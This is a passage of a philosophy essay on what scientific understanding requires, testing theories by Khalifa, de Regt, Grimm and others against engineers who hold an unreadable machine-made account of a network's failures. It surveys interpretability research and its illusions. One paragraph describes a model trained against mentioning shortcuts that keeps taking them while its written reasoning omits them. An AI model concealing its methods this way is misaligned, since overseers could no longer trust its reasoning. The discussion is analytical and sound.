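So far the engineers fail to understand because they don't know what is in their account. Suppose they came to know every statement in it, like the pupil with the rote explanation. Some philosophers think they might still not understand.

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) proposes what he calls the simple view, that to understand a phenomenon scientifically is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Both the grasp and the correctness are necessary. Young-earth creationists may fully grasp their story that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year, but they don't understand how the canyon formed, because the story is false. The engineers also lack understanding on this view, because they have a correct explanation but don't grasp it.

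For Strevens, grasping an explanation means grasping that its statements are true and that they are related in the right way, for example that the conclusion follows from the premises. He argues, against Khalifa, that this takes more than knowledge. A person might know Newton's laws, and know from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, without seeing how. Strevens thinks this person does not understand Kepler's laws.

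Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, adds the example of a student who can even use what she knows. Biologists often model a population as if any two animals were equally likely to mate. They correct for the error by using an "effective" population size, which is smaller than the real one. The student has memorized which formula for the effective size applies in which situation. She correctly calculates how fast genetic variants will disappear, but she doesn't know why anyone would use a number that differs from the real population size. Strevens accepts that she knows a correct explanation, because she learned it from a competent teacher, but he thinks her understanding is limited.

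Khalifa argued in 2012 that the theory of explanation, with an account of how people come to know explanations, already covers everything philosophically interesting about understanding. Mark Newman replied in *EMU and inference* (2014) with the example of his four-year-old daughter. He tells her that air moves at different speeds above and below an aeroplane's wing, that the pressure is therefore greater below, and that this keeps the plane up. She knows what the words mean, can memorise the sentences and believes them because she trusts him, so Newman concludes that she knows the explanation, even though she just stares at him if he asks how a hang-glider stays up.

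Newman's philosophy students hear the same explanation and see at once that it applies to hang-gliders. They don't remember enough physics to work out what would happen if the wing's area doubled, but Newman counts them as understanding why the plane flies. In his view, they can infer lift from the difference in pressure, whereas his daughter only knows that the difference produces lift.

Newman gives a second example, from logic, that is closer to the test case. A student learns that "if A, then not B" follows from "not both A and B". She knows what each line means and that the rules permit each step, but she accepts this on authority and doesn't see that the two statements amount to the same thing. She knows that the conclusion follows but hasn't inferred it. Newman argues that learning more facts would not amount to inferring it, because inferring is something a person does. He presents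 Khalifa with a dilemma. If understanding is only knowledge of facts, Newman's daughter understands flight. If it also includes the ability to make the right inferences, philosophers need a theory of that ability, which existing theories of explanation don't provide. Newman sketches such a theory, in which a person understands an explanation when the mental rules that represent its parts trigger each other in the right order.

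In *EMU Defended* (2015), Khalifa replies that he never meant to exclude abilities. People need abilities to know anything, as they need eyesight to know what is in front of them, and to know a correct explanation they need to be able to tell it from incorrect ones. He claims that understanding takes no abilities beyond these. He also argues that Newman's students know more facts than the child. They know that a difference in pressure explains the flight of hang-gliders as well as that of aeroplanes, and they know in more detail how the pressure is connected with the flight. Since a person who can explain more understands more, the received view correctly implies that the students understand more than the child, without any special theory of inference. He puts the burden of proof on those who want such a theory.

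The general question seems to me unsettled between Newman and Khalifa, but the question about the engineers does not. Khalifa is right that the child knows less than the students, and by his 2017 standards she also does badly because she has never considered another explanation of how planes stay up. But he can explain her poor understanding only because he counts so much as part of knowing an explanation well. The more he includes, the less his theory supports saying that people understand when they know only that their account is correct. The engineers don't know what any line of their derivation means, whereas Newman's logic student knows what every line of hers means, so they fall short of the person Newman and Khalifa are arguing about.

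Unlike the child, who can say nothing about hang-gliders, the engineers can put a new question to the program and get a correct answer. Henk de Regt, for whom understanding depends on skill in using a theory, might count this ability toward understanding. On the received view it doesn't count, because the child would not learn why a hang-glider flies from a correct answer about it.

### Do the weights already explain the network?

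A more basic objection to the received view concerns the word "explanation". A network's weights and architecture together describe its computation completely and correctly, and several companies publish both for their models. If having a correct description were enough for understanding, everyone who downloaded them would understand the model.

Knowing the content of a correct description may not be enough for understanding. Someone with a superhuman memory could memorize all of the network's trillion weights. She would then know the content of a complete and correct description, but she would seem no closer than the rest of us to understanding why the network fails four times in a million.

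The natural reply is that the weights describe the network without explaining it. Höhl, following the psychologist Hayne Reese, says that a description answers what happens and an explanation answers why. The sentence "The sky is blue, and the atmosphere scatters blue light more than other colours" states two facts. Replacing "and" with "because" makes the second fact the reason for the first.

Unfortunately, the weights seem to pass this test too. The network gave its answer *because* it multiplied these inputs by these weights, and so on to the last layer. The weights also meet most of Khalifa's conditions for a correct explanation. The fact being explained must be true, and the network does fail four times in a million. The explanation must make a difference to that fact, which Khalifa usually takes to mean that the fact would have been different if the explanation had not held, and different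 weights would have produced a different failure rate. The explanation must also be acceptable on any reasonable view about what exists, and nobody doubts that the weights exist. That leaves what he calls local constraints, which vary with the fact in question, the standards of the discipline and the interests of the inquirer.

Ylikoski (2019), in a review of Khalifa's book, argues that Khalifa says too little about what explanations are and even less about how they relate to each other, and that a shallow theory of explanation leads to a thin theory of understanding. The test case supports this criticism. If the local constraints require explanations of networks to be readable by people, the weights and the unreadable account both fail, but only because the standard already includes the conclusion. If the constraints require only that a program can calculate the failure rate from the account,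 the weights pass, since a program can run the network on every input or, more realistically, on a large sample.

A stricter idea of making a difference works better because it excludes irrelevant details. An explanation of a fire that listed everything in the house an hour before it broke out would include the faulty heater, but also the pattern of the wallpaper. Together, the things listed made a difference to the fire, but the list doesn't separate what mattered from what didn't. Strevens argues that scientific models often make this separation by leaving things out. For example, physicists use the ideal gas model to explain why the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks. The model sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero. Strevens interprets this as a true claim that the forces make no difference to the relation between pressure and volume, not as a false claim that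 they don't exist.

An explanation has to include claims like this, but the weights don't contain them. In ARC's example of a circuit with a hundred input bits, the wiring implies that ninety of the bits have no effect on the output, but that claim doesn't appear in the wiring diagram. Likewise, a trillion weights may imply that three rare conditions are independent of each other, even though the file doesn't contain that claim. The woman who knows all the weights by heart would still have to do a great deal of work to find out what the failures depend on.

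Whether this reply also disqualifies the unreadable account depends on what the account contains, not on its length. An account that only translated the weights into another notation would explain nothing. An account that stated which parts of the calculation affect the failure rate, and which parts vary independently, would be an explanation even if it ran to a trillion symbols. A real account would probably be a mixture of the two. If Matolcsi is right that a language model contains a great many brute facts, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", then the parts of the account that merely record them explain no more than the weights do.

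The program can calculate the failure rate, but that doesn't show which kind of account the engineers have. Wu and colleagues' method deduces a random network's average output from the weights alone, with an explanation that is empty in ARC's terms. So either those weights explain the average output, or a program can deduce a number from a file that doesn't explain it. The second seems more plausible. If so, deducing the failure rate from the account without running the network is good evidence that the account is useful, but not that it is an explanation.

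This creates a further difficulty for the engineers, because on the received view they have to know that the account *explains* the failure rate, not only that it is true. A program could check every statement in the account against the network and establish that all of them were true, but a copy of the weights would also pass. To certify an explanation, the program would need a formal test that distinguishes explanations from other true accounts. ARC has no such test so far because it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though some researchers hope that a measure of compression could serve.

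### What a knower needs

Khalifa's theory lets context decide how much understanding is enough, but every context requires at least a correct explanation. Khalifa knows little about why his car moves beyond the fact that pressing the pedal makes it go. He says this is enough to understand why the car moves when he is driving in Vermont, but not when he is in a repair shop. The pedal is a crude explanation of why the car moves, whereas the engineers' figure for how often the network fails doesn't explain why it fails that often. An insurer may reasonably be satisfied with the failure rate, but only because the insurer needs to know the rate and doesn't need to understand it.

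However, the minimum for understanding is low. If researchers extracted from the account one true reason for a fair share of the failures, as the tester did with the dates, the engineers would understand a little of why the network fails, even if they had to trust that the program was right. The rest of the account would add to their understanding only as they learned it.

Even this undemanding view requires someone to know the content of an explanation well enough to tell it from a rival. It does not require the knower to be human. Khalifa defines ideal understanding as understanding that no one could possibly improve on, where "possibly" means logically possible, not "humanly possible".

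## Understanding as skill with an intelligible theory

Henk de Regt's theory requires more of the engineers than Khalifa's does. De Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they know how to work with, so knowing every line of a correct explanation is not enough.

De Haro and de Regt (2018), in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*, describe a student who says that the greenhouse effect causes global warming. The answer is correct, but it only shows that he knows the cause. To understand the warming, he must be able to apply this knowledge and see what follows from it in particular cases. For instance, he might work out why a desert cools so fast after sunset when the air above it holds little water vapour.

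Scientists need skills of this kind because a theory doesn't explain anything until somebody applies it. The general equations of quantum mechanics do not describe real hydrogen atoms, so a physicist has to construct a model of the atom and decide what to simplify, for example by treating the nucleus as a point that never moves. Neither the theory nor the data determine which simplifications are good. De Haro and de Regt call the ability to choose well a form of tacit knowledge, which scientists acquire through education and practice, and claim that strict rules or algorithms cannot replace it.

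De Regt defines intelligibility as the value that scientists attribute to the qualities of a theory that make it easier to use. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if it has an explanation that draws on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and doesn't contradict itself.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

Intelligibility could easily become a matter of taste, so de Regt proposes an objective test. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations.

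One of his cases from physics is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls of their container. If someone heats the gas, the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Anyone who knows the theory can see that the pressure will rise without calculating by how much.

The same skill helped physicists build better models. Warming a gas by one degree takes more heat if the gas can expand than if its volume stays fixed, and for air the ratio between the two amounts is about 1.4. The first kinetic models, in which molecules could only travel from place to place, gave 1.67. If molecules can also spin, some of the heat goes into spinning, so both amounts increase equally and the ratio moves closer to 1. A physicist can see that this change goes in the right direction before doing the calculation, which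 gives 1.40 for molecules shaped like dumbbells.

A recent example from astrophysics is closer to the test case, because a computer did the calculating. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, describe a simulation of a massive black hole tearing a star apart. Astrophysicists wanted to know why such events give off visible and ultraviolet light. In the simulation, a bubble of gas formed around the remains of the star, and its surface was the right temperature to emit that light. Models like this are complicated, so it may not be obvious which assumptions produced the result. De Regt and his co-authors think that astrophysicists understand the signal only when they can trace it back through the simulation. Some do this by picturing how the gas moves, and others use a mathematical derivation. So people can leave the arithmetic to a machine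 and still understand the result, provided they can see roughly why it comes out as it does.

De Regt offers his test only as a sufficient condition for intelligibility. A theory may be intelligible in other ways, especially in fields that use little mathematics. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, objects that a sufficient condition can't show that a theory is unintelligible, although de Regt sometimes uses his as if it could. Lawler also thinks that recognising a theory's consequences is a sign that people can use it, not a condition for its being intelligible. So if the engineers fail the test, it doesn't strictly follow that their account is unintelligible to them, but anyone defending them would still have to say how else they can use it.

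### Whose skills count

Intelligibility depends on people's skills as well as on the theory, so it can change while the theory stays the same. In the mid-1920s, physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics. Werner Heisenberg's used arrays of numbers that did not represent anything one could picture, and Erwin Schrödinger, whose version used waves, complained about this. Wolfgang Pauli had already predicted that physicists would find the new concepts easy to visualise once those concepts were established, and students now learn both versions.

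De Haro and de Regt go further and discuss theories of quantum gravity in which space and time don't exist at the basic level. Nobody can directly picture a world without space, but they argue that physicists can still find such theories intelligible by using tools such as approximations and analogies with familiar theories. Strange concepts alone are therefore not a good reason to dismiss the account in the test case.

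Even a very long explanation can be intelligible. Nobody could read a list of the positions and speeds of the more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air, but the kinetic theory is intelligible because a few ideas are enough to foresee what the gas will do. An account with a trillion parameters could be intelligible in the same way if people had a few ideas that let them foresee its main consequences. Perhaps they could learn to do this, but in the test case they have no such ideas.

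De Regt's definitions refer to scientists, their skills and their context, but don't require the scientists to be human. The main obstacle for a machine is his claim, made with De Haro, that algorithms can't replace these skills. This would seem to rule out a program that only applies fixed rules to an account, as ARC's estimator would. It's less clear that it rules out a trained network, since nobody wrote down the rules such a network follows, and de Regt has since worked on tests of understanding for machines. However, a program's skill would not make the account intelligible to the engineers, just as Schrödinger's skill with waves did not make them intelligible to people who lacked that skill.

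### A network that people have read

People can pass de Regt's test for some small networks. The best-known example is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, that adds numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. After 112 comes 0, so 100 plus 20 is 7. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how the network does this. They had trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add the others as well.

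The network represents each number as a position on a circle. It uses identities from school trigonometry to combine the positions of the two inputs into the position of their sum, and it does this on five circles at once. The circles differ in the distance between consecutive numbers, which is 14/113 of a full turn on one circle and 35/113 on another. Each possible answer gets a score on every circle, which is highest if the answer is at the same position as the sum and lowest if it is on the opposite side. The network adds up each answer's scores and outputs the answer with the highest total.

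A reader of this explanation can predict much of the network's behavior without running it. If both inputs change but their sum stays the same, the scores should hardly change. The reader can also see why one circle would be unreliable. On the circle with steps of 14/113, an answer that is too high by 8 lands 112/113 of a turn past the right position, which puts it almost back at that position. It gets 0.998 of the top score, while an answer that is too high by 1 gets only 0.71. A network with just this circle would therefore be more likely to miss by 8 than by 1. The other circles prevent this mistake. On the circle with steps of 35/113, for instance, an answer that is off by 8 lands almost opposite the right one and gets close to the lowest score.

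Working out the decimals takes a calculator, but one can see without them that 14 times 8 is nearly 113 and that this will cause trouble. This is what de Regt means by recognising a characteristic consequence. Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to predict that the network would get worse if they removed one of the five circles from its computation, and it did. Removing other parts of the signal did no harm.

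Understanding the explanation also lets a person recognise a network that it does not fit. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design could learn another method for the same task. These networks are less confident when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of a circle. Under the original explanation, the scores should depend only on the sum, so someone who understands it would suspect a different method straight away.

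### What the engineers can foresee

Suppose someone asks the engineers in the test case whether their network will fail more often if its users write longer questions. The engineers can use the program to find out, and it might calculate a new rate of seven in a million. But they couldn't have predicted whether the rate would go up or down, and they still can't explain why it went up. To find out whether shorter questions in another language would have the same effect, they would have to run the program again, as they would for any other change.

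Oddly, the engineers might satisfy de Regt's criterion for understanding if one takes it literally. It requires an explanation that draws on an intelligible theory. If we grant that the account is an explanation, the theory behind it could be quite intelligible to the engineers, who know how a network multiplies and adds and may also know the program's rules, such as the rule for multiplying the probabilities of independent events. They get lost only when the program applies these rules a trillion times.

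This looks like a flaw in the wording of the criterion. Lawler argues that an explanation's existence can't be enough for understanding, because someone has to stand in some relation to it. De Regt maintains that understanding requires access to the explanation, but he left this out of the criterion. In 2026, he and his co-authors proposed a change that also fixes this flaw, though they made it for a different reason. They noticed that biologists and neuroscientists often build models without much help from a theory, so they suggested that scientists need an intelligible *representation* of the phenomenon, which could be a theory or a model. The engineers' only representation of why the network fails is the account, and it isn't intelligible to them.

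But the engineers do get correct answers from the program. De Regt (2015) describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave, and one could say the engineers have this ability as long as the program is running. In the same sense, a passenger has the ability to get across London by taxi, while the driver has a skill, which includes knowing what to do when a bridge is closed. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, applies a similar distinction to science done with AI and argues that practical understanding requires skills rather than abilities.

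De Regt's writing suggests that he would agree. In his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, he imagines an oracle whose predictions are always right. Scientists would not be content with it, because they would want to know how it produces its predictions. They would have the same complaint about a second black box offered as an explanation of the oracle. The engineers are in this position, since their network was a black box and they now have a second one that makes correct predictions about it.

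After several thousand questions, an experienced engineer might develop a feel for the answers and become quite good at guessing when the failure rate will rise. However, she could have learned much of this by watching the network itself, at least for failures common enough to observe. She would have a skill with the network, like a mechanic who can tell from the noise that an engine is about to stall, but she would not be using the account to explain anything.

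### Huygens, and whether skill is only a means

The historian of science Steffen Ducheyne argued that an early version of the criterion, which de Regt developed with Dennis Dieks, was too strong. In that version, for scientists to understand, their skills had to match the qualities that made a theory intelligible to them. Ducheyne's counterexample is Christiaan Huygens, who thought a proper explanation of gravity had to involve matter pushing on matter. Huygens found it absurd that bodies attracted each other across empty space in Isaac Newton's theory, yet he followed Newton's reasoning, both in outline and in its mathematics. For example, he knew that if Newton was right, the earth would bulge by a different amount at the equator.

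The case is less of a problem for de Regt's present view. Huygens could see what followed from Newton's theory, so he passes the test, and he rejected the theory for other reasons. The case shows that finding a theory intelligible is different from accepting its picture of the world. An engineer who found the concepts in an account bizarre could still understand it if she knew what followed from them. The engineers in the test case have no opinion about the concepts in their account because they don't know what those concepts are.

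Khalifa objects more generally, in line with his reply to Newman, that skills matter only as a means of getting to know explanations. Even if de Regt is right that a person needs skill in deduction to understand a deductive explanation, Khalifa asks whether anyone needed a theory of understanding to find that out.

De Regt can reply that the skill often comes before the explanation. Nobody could have known that spinning molecules explain the behaviour of air until a physicist had thought of the model and seen that it might work. Khalifa has since moved some way towards de Regt's view. In *Should Friends and Frenemies of Understanding be Friends?* (2023), he considers combining the two theories, and says that de Regt's theory improves his own account of how scientists consider explanations, while his does better on how they compare and evaluate them.

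The reply shows that skill is important for finding explanations, but not that a person who has been given one needs the same skill. Suppose a machine discovered the explanation of the modular-addition network, and a student who could never have discovered it herself then read it. If she can see why a single circle would make the network miss by 8, there is little reason to deny that she understands, and Khalifa could say that she simply knows the explanation well. It is hard to describe someone who knows an explanation this well but can foresee nothing, so the two philosophers may disagree less about who understands than about whether to call understanding a skill or a kind of knowledge. They don't need to disagree about the engineers. Even if skill is only a means to explanatory knowledge, and a machine could perhaps provide that knowledge in some other way, the program has given the engineers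 only its results.

### The feeling that an explanation is right

J. D. Trout distrusts the sense of understanding altogether. People accept an explanation when it feels right, and Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, attributes this feeling partly to two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. Alchemists surely had the feeling of understanding, and so did the physician Galen when he blamed melancholy on black bile. Trout thinks people have had more counterfeit experiences of understanding than genuine ones.

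Petri Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* that scientists, too, overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists who trust AI tools to make up for their own limitations may come to believe that they understand more about the world than they do. The engineers run the same risk, because after a year of correct answers from their program, they could easily start to feel that they know how the network works.

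In *Discussion note* (2004), De Regt answered Trout by defending a kind of understanding that consists in skill rather than a feeling. This distinction helps against both hindsight bias and overconfidence. People who must predict a result before it is calculated can't benefit from hindsight, and overconfident people will sometimes predict wrongly and be found out. If the engineers felt that they understood their network, asking them how it would handle longer inputs would reveal their mistake.

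In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout replied that de Regt had misread him, since he had never called understanding irrelevant. He had distinguished genuine understanding from counterfeit, and he held that an explanation must be accurate to provide the genuine kind. De Regt's test does not guarantee accuracy. Trout quotes Ptolemy, who argued that if the earth were not in the middle of the universe, the length of daylight could not change over the year as it does. Ptolemy was reasoning, apparently with some skill, to a characteristic consequence of a theory that wrongly put the earth there.

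De Regt accepts that a theory can be intelligible without being true. In his 2015 article he even makes intelligibility, rather than truth, the crucial condition for understanding, partly because physicists learn so much from models they know to be false. He still requires an explanation to fit what we observe. For neural networks this is a weak safeguard against false explanations, because two explanations can fit everything a network does but describe different mechanisms.

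### Readable explanations that are wrong

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions a case in which researchers found two explanations of the same kind of network that cannot both be right. Addition modulo 113 is a group operation, and so is combining rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Researchers trained small networks to compute that single rearrangement.

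In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda extended the circle explanation to these networks. They concluded that a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, multiplies the two matrices and looks for the answer whose matrix fits the product. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded that such networks instead sort rearrangements into classes. One class might contain every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place. If the next rearrangement moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the two together move the first object to fifth place, and enough facts like this determine the answer.

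A person can follow either explanation and use it to make predictions. Both predict the networks' outputs almost perfectly, because both describe correct methods and the networks almost always give the correct answer. The dispute is about which explanation is faithful, meaning that its steps match the ones the network carries out.

Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a proof. One can always establish a network's accuracy by running it on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. But if an explanation captures the network's structure, it should be possible to use that structure to prove the network's accuracy with less work. The team found structure that both earlier groups had missed and wrote a new explanation that partly unifies the old ones. The resulting proof took about a third as long as trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least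 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks they had trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

The earlier explanations may have been incomplete rather than false. The new one is evidently incomplete too, since more than half of the networks did not get the 95 percent guarantee. But people had read the earlier explanations carefully and found them convincing, and only a calculation revealed how little those explanations could establish about the networks.

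Researchers have also documented several "interpretability illusions", in which a method produces a clear and plausible but misleading explanation. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model. A common way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they have in common. The researchers did this with sentences from four collections of text. A neuron often appeared to respond to one simple theme in one collection and to an unrelated theme in another. Someone who had looked at only one collection would have had a simple explanation and no reason to doubt it.

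Experiments on a network's internals can also mislead. To test whether part of the signal carries a piece of information, researchers copy that part from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes as expected. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda showed that it can do so because the copying activates a pathway that is normally inactive. The experiment then seems to confirm an explanation that doesn't describe what the network normally does. Dan Friedman and colleagues found a related problem with simplified versions of networks, which people make because they are easier to read. The simplified versions could match the originals closely on familiar data but behave differently on new kinds of input, where people would most want to rely on an explanation.

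The reasoning a language model writes out before it answers is often the most readable account of its behaviour. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever this reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them. In the second case, a reader could easily follow the reasoning without learning about the shortcuts.

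## Understanding as grasping what depends on what

Stephen Grimm holds that to understand why something is so, one has to grasp what it depends on. On his theory, the central failure of written reasoning that leaves out a model's shortcuts is that it doesn't show a reader what the model's answers depend on.

Like Khalifa, Grimm counts understanding as a kind of knowledge, and like de Regt, he thinks that a person who understands can do something that a merely well-informed person can't. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, imagines that the speedometer and all the other gauges in his old Volkswagen have gone dead. A mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is faulty. Grimm has excellent reason to believe that the gauges are dead because of the switch, but he has no idea how a bad switch could stop a speedometer.

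More information of the same kind may not help. A pupil, like Newman's logic student, can accept every step of a proof on her teacher's word without ever seeing why the theorem is true. Grimm concludes that no number of such assents amounts to grasping why it is true.

Grimm borrows his account of what is missing from the philosopher James Woodward. A person who grasps a dependence can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who grasps how the gauges depend on the switch could say, for instance, whether they would work again if a mechanic wired them straight to the battery. Grimm thinks this is also why people value understanding so highly, since knowing which changes lead to which results lets them bring about the results they want.

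In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm adds that a person who understands something grasps a relation between things, not a sentence that reports the relation. He compares this with knowing that 207 + 86 = 293. Someone who trusts a calculator knows that the sum is 293, and if a reliable teacher tells her that it couldn't have been anything else, she knows that too. But she still hasn't seen for herself that it couldn't, and hearing more true sentences about the sum won't change this. She would have to see a relation between the numbers.

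One thing can depend on another without any force acting between them. For example, Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died. The properties of a whole also depend on those of its parts. A network's failure rate depends mathematically on its weights, and Grimm's theory applies here because it covers all kinds of dependence.

The dependence must also be real, and in 2006 Grimm thought that a person must not have identified it by luck. He describes blacksmiths who put chestnuts on a very hot anvil and time the hammer to land just as the heat bursts the nut. One day a smith forgets to heat the anvil, so the hammer really breaks the chestnut. A visitor called Becky concludes that the blow broke it. She is right, but she would have drawn the same conclusion on any other day and been wrong, so Grimm denies that she understands. (In the later paper he is more willing to accept that someone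 can understand through luck.) In the test case, the program's check protects well against this kind of luck, since it should reject an account of a mechanism that the network doesn't use. But unlike Becky, who at least had an idea of what broke the chestnut, the engineers have no idea what makes their network fail.

### The fire chief's answer

The best-known argument against treating understanding as knowledge comes from Duncan Pritchard. In his example, a family comes home to find their house burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief says the wiring was faulty. According to Pritchard, the boy now knows why the house burned down, because a reliable expert has told him the cause in words he knows. But he doesn't understand why it burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. If Pritchard is right, testimony can give someone knowledge of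 a cause without giving them understanding.

Alison Hills gives the example of a woman who believes, on the word of an authority she is right to trust, that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. If a friend asks her about eating fish, or animals that live in better conditions, she may not know how to answer.

Grimm replies that whether the boy understands depends on what he does with the chief's answer. If he just says yes to it and repeats it to his friends, he doesn't understand, but it's also doubtful that he knows the cause. He may only believe that whatever the chief said is true, like the boy who trusts the explanation in Susan's sealed envelope. If he instead takes in that the house would still be standing if the wires had been sound, he has grasped a dependence, and Grimm credits him with some understanding. The chief understands much more because he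 knows what about the wiring led to the fire, but the difference is one of degree.

Grimm defends this low threshold with the example of chopping an onion. He thinks he understands why his eyes water, since he knows it's because of the onion and not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist could name the sulphur compounds responsible and predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. But if Grimm needed the chemistry to understand at all, one could just as well demand the physics underneath it, and hardly anybody would understand anything.

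Testimony can convey far more to a hearer who already knows something about the subject. An electrician who hears the same words as the boy, "faulty wiring", can picture a loose connection heating up behind the plaster, and can guess which of the neighbours' houses, built by the same firm, need checking. Lawler says the difference is in content, because a person who knows why something happened needs only the information that one thing depended on another, while a person who understands why also needs the facts or principles that connect them. The electrician already had those facts, and the chief could have taught the boy a few of them in five minutes. So Pritchard's case shows that how much a person understands from being told something depends on what they already know, not that nobody can gain understanding this way.

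The engineers in the test case have heard only a verdict and a failure rate, and nobody could learn from these what the failures depend on, however much they already knew. But the engineers know enough to use a fuller explanation. If the program passed on the tester's discovery about dates, they would expect more trouble with British users than with American ones, and they would see that spelling out the month should help.

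The engineers do not seem to meet Grimm's low threshold yet, because they have not ruled anything out. The boy who knows that there would have been no fire if the wires had been sound is singling out the wiring from everything else in the house. Grimm likewise rules out the shirt when he blames the onion. The engineers know that the network would probably fail at a different rate if its weights were different, but that explanation covers everything in the network.

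### Control and manipulation

Hills describes in more detail what a person who understands can do. In 2016 she wrote that someone who grasps the relationship between a fact and the reason for it has that relationship under her control, and that this control consists of six abilities. A person who understands why the house burned down can follow someone else's explanation of the fire and explain it in her own words. She can conclude from faulty wiring that a fire is likely, and she can give the wiring as the reason when she learns of the fire. She can also make both kinds of inference in similar cases, concluding that a fire is likely in a barn with gnawed cables, or giving the reason when a barn has burned down for a slightly different one.

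Hills asks for more than Grimm does. What-if questions mostly run from a cause to its effects, but Hills also wants a person to be able to work back from an effect to its cause and to put the explanation into words. A mechanic who can foresee what any adjustment will do to an engine, but can't explain engines to anybody, could meet Grimm's standard but not hers. Hills also describes the relationship as one between propositions, while Grimm describes it as one between things in the world, and she does not think understanding is a form of knowledge.

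Daniel Wilkenfeld's theory of 2013 is broader than either. Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, quotes the definition. Roughly, a person understands a thing if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify in small ways, and the modified version would let her draw useful inferences about the thing or act on it effectively. For example, someone who understands the London Underground can close a station in her head and find another route. Wilkenfeld intends the definition to cover people and works of art as well as events, so the representation need not be about causes or dependence. How useful the inferences have to be varies with the context. A child may understand the geography of Scotland by the standards of a primary school, though the same knowledge wouldn't impress a committee that was hiring a professor of geography. (Wilkenfeld later proposed a different theory,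 based on compression.)

Kelp objects that this is too generous. He imagines a biologist who makes up a detailed story in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the ocean. She can alter the story, correct small errors in it and draw many conclusions from it, but none of this helps her understand how the elephant evolved. Wilkenfeld can reply that if the story is false, the biologist's conclusions about elephants would be false too, and so not much use. Kelp adds that the story might be accurate by chance. This is a stronger objection, but its success depends on whether someone can understand something when they got it right by luck, and Grimm has leaned both ways on that.

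Kelp's other objection applies to Hills as well. He imagines a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but can't draw inferences or make predictions. Kelp thinks this being would still understand everything. If he is right, the ability to manipulate a representation is only an aid for creatures with limited knowledge. The example is less of a problem for Grimm, because the being could be said to see every dependence at once and have nothing left to work out. However, it's hard to be confident about such a remote case, and the test case can be altered to describe someone in nearly the opposite position, who can obtain any answer but knows hardly any in advance.

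### A machine that answers every what-if question

Suppose that one of the engineers still can't read the account but can ask the program any what-if question about the network and always get a correct answer. She can ask how often the network would fail if its users wrote in Portuguese, or if someone deleted a certain group of weights. (ARC requires something similar of its estimator when it varies the context.) She seems to do very well by Woodward's standard, because she can consult the program and correctly tell anyone what would happen if things were different. She also has the control that Grimm values so highly. If she wants to halve the failure rate, she can test a thousand changes on the program before she makes one to the network.

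The ability is arguably hers and not the program's, because people do a lot of their thinking with equipment. Most people can multiply two three-digit numbers only with pen and paper, and nobody says the ability belongs to the paper. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that equipment can literally be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, which is on 53rd Street. Inga, who has no such illness, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers claim that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

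In the same way, an engineer who always has the program at hand and relies on it without hesitation might, together with the program, count as a single thinker. That thinker could answer any what-if question, so on Grimm's view there would be a good case that it understands the network.

However, Otto can read every entry in his notebook, and he accepted each one before he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers mention this earlier acceptance among the features that make the notebook part of his mind, though they weren't sure it was essential. The engineer has never accepted any particular line of the account, because she doesn't know what any of them means.

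Even if the argument works, it may show only that the engineer has beliefs, not that the engineer understands. Otto's notebook gives him a belief about an address. By analogy, the program would give the engineer a great many beliefs about what the failure rate would be if one thing or another changed. Each of these beliefs is an assent, and Grimm used the example of the pupil and the proof to argue that assents don't add up to a grasp. Stuart similarly argues that having more details available doesn't amount to understanding, just as standing in an archive doesn't amount to understanding history.

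A defender could reply that the single thinker includes the program's calculations as well as its answers, and that the grasp lies in the calculations. But then the engineer contributes very little to it. A person who multiplies on paper carries out the steps herself, whereas here the program carries them out and would give the same answers to anyone who typed in the same questions.

The what-if test also seems too easy to pass if a device is allowed to supply the answers. Anyone who has a network can already find out what a change would do by changing a copy and running it. The program is faster and handles rare failures, but if access to correct answers were enough for understanding, researchers would have understood a great deal about their networks as soon as they could run them.

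### What the engineer still cannot do

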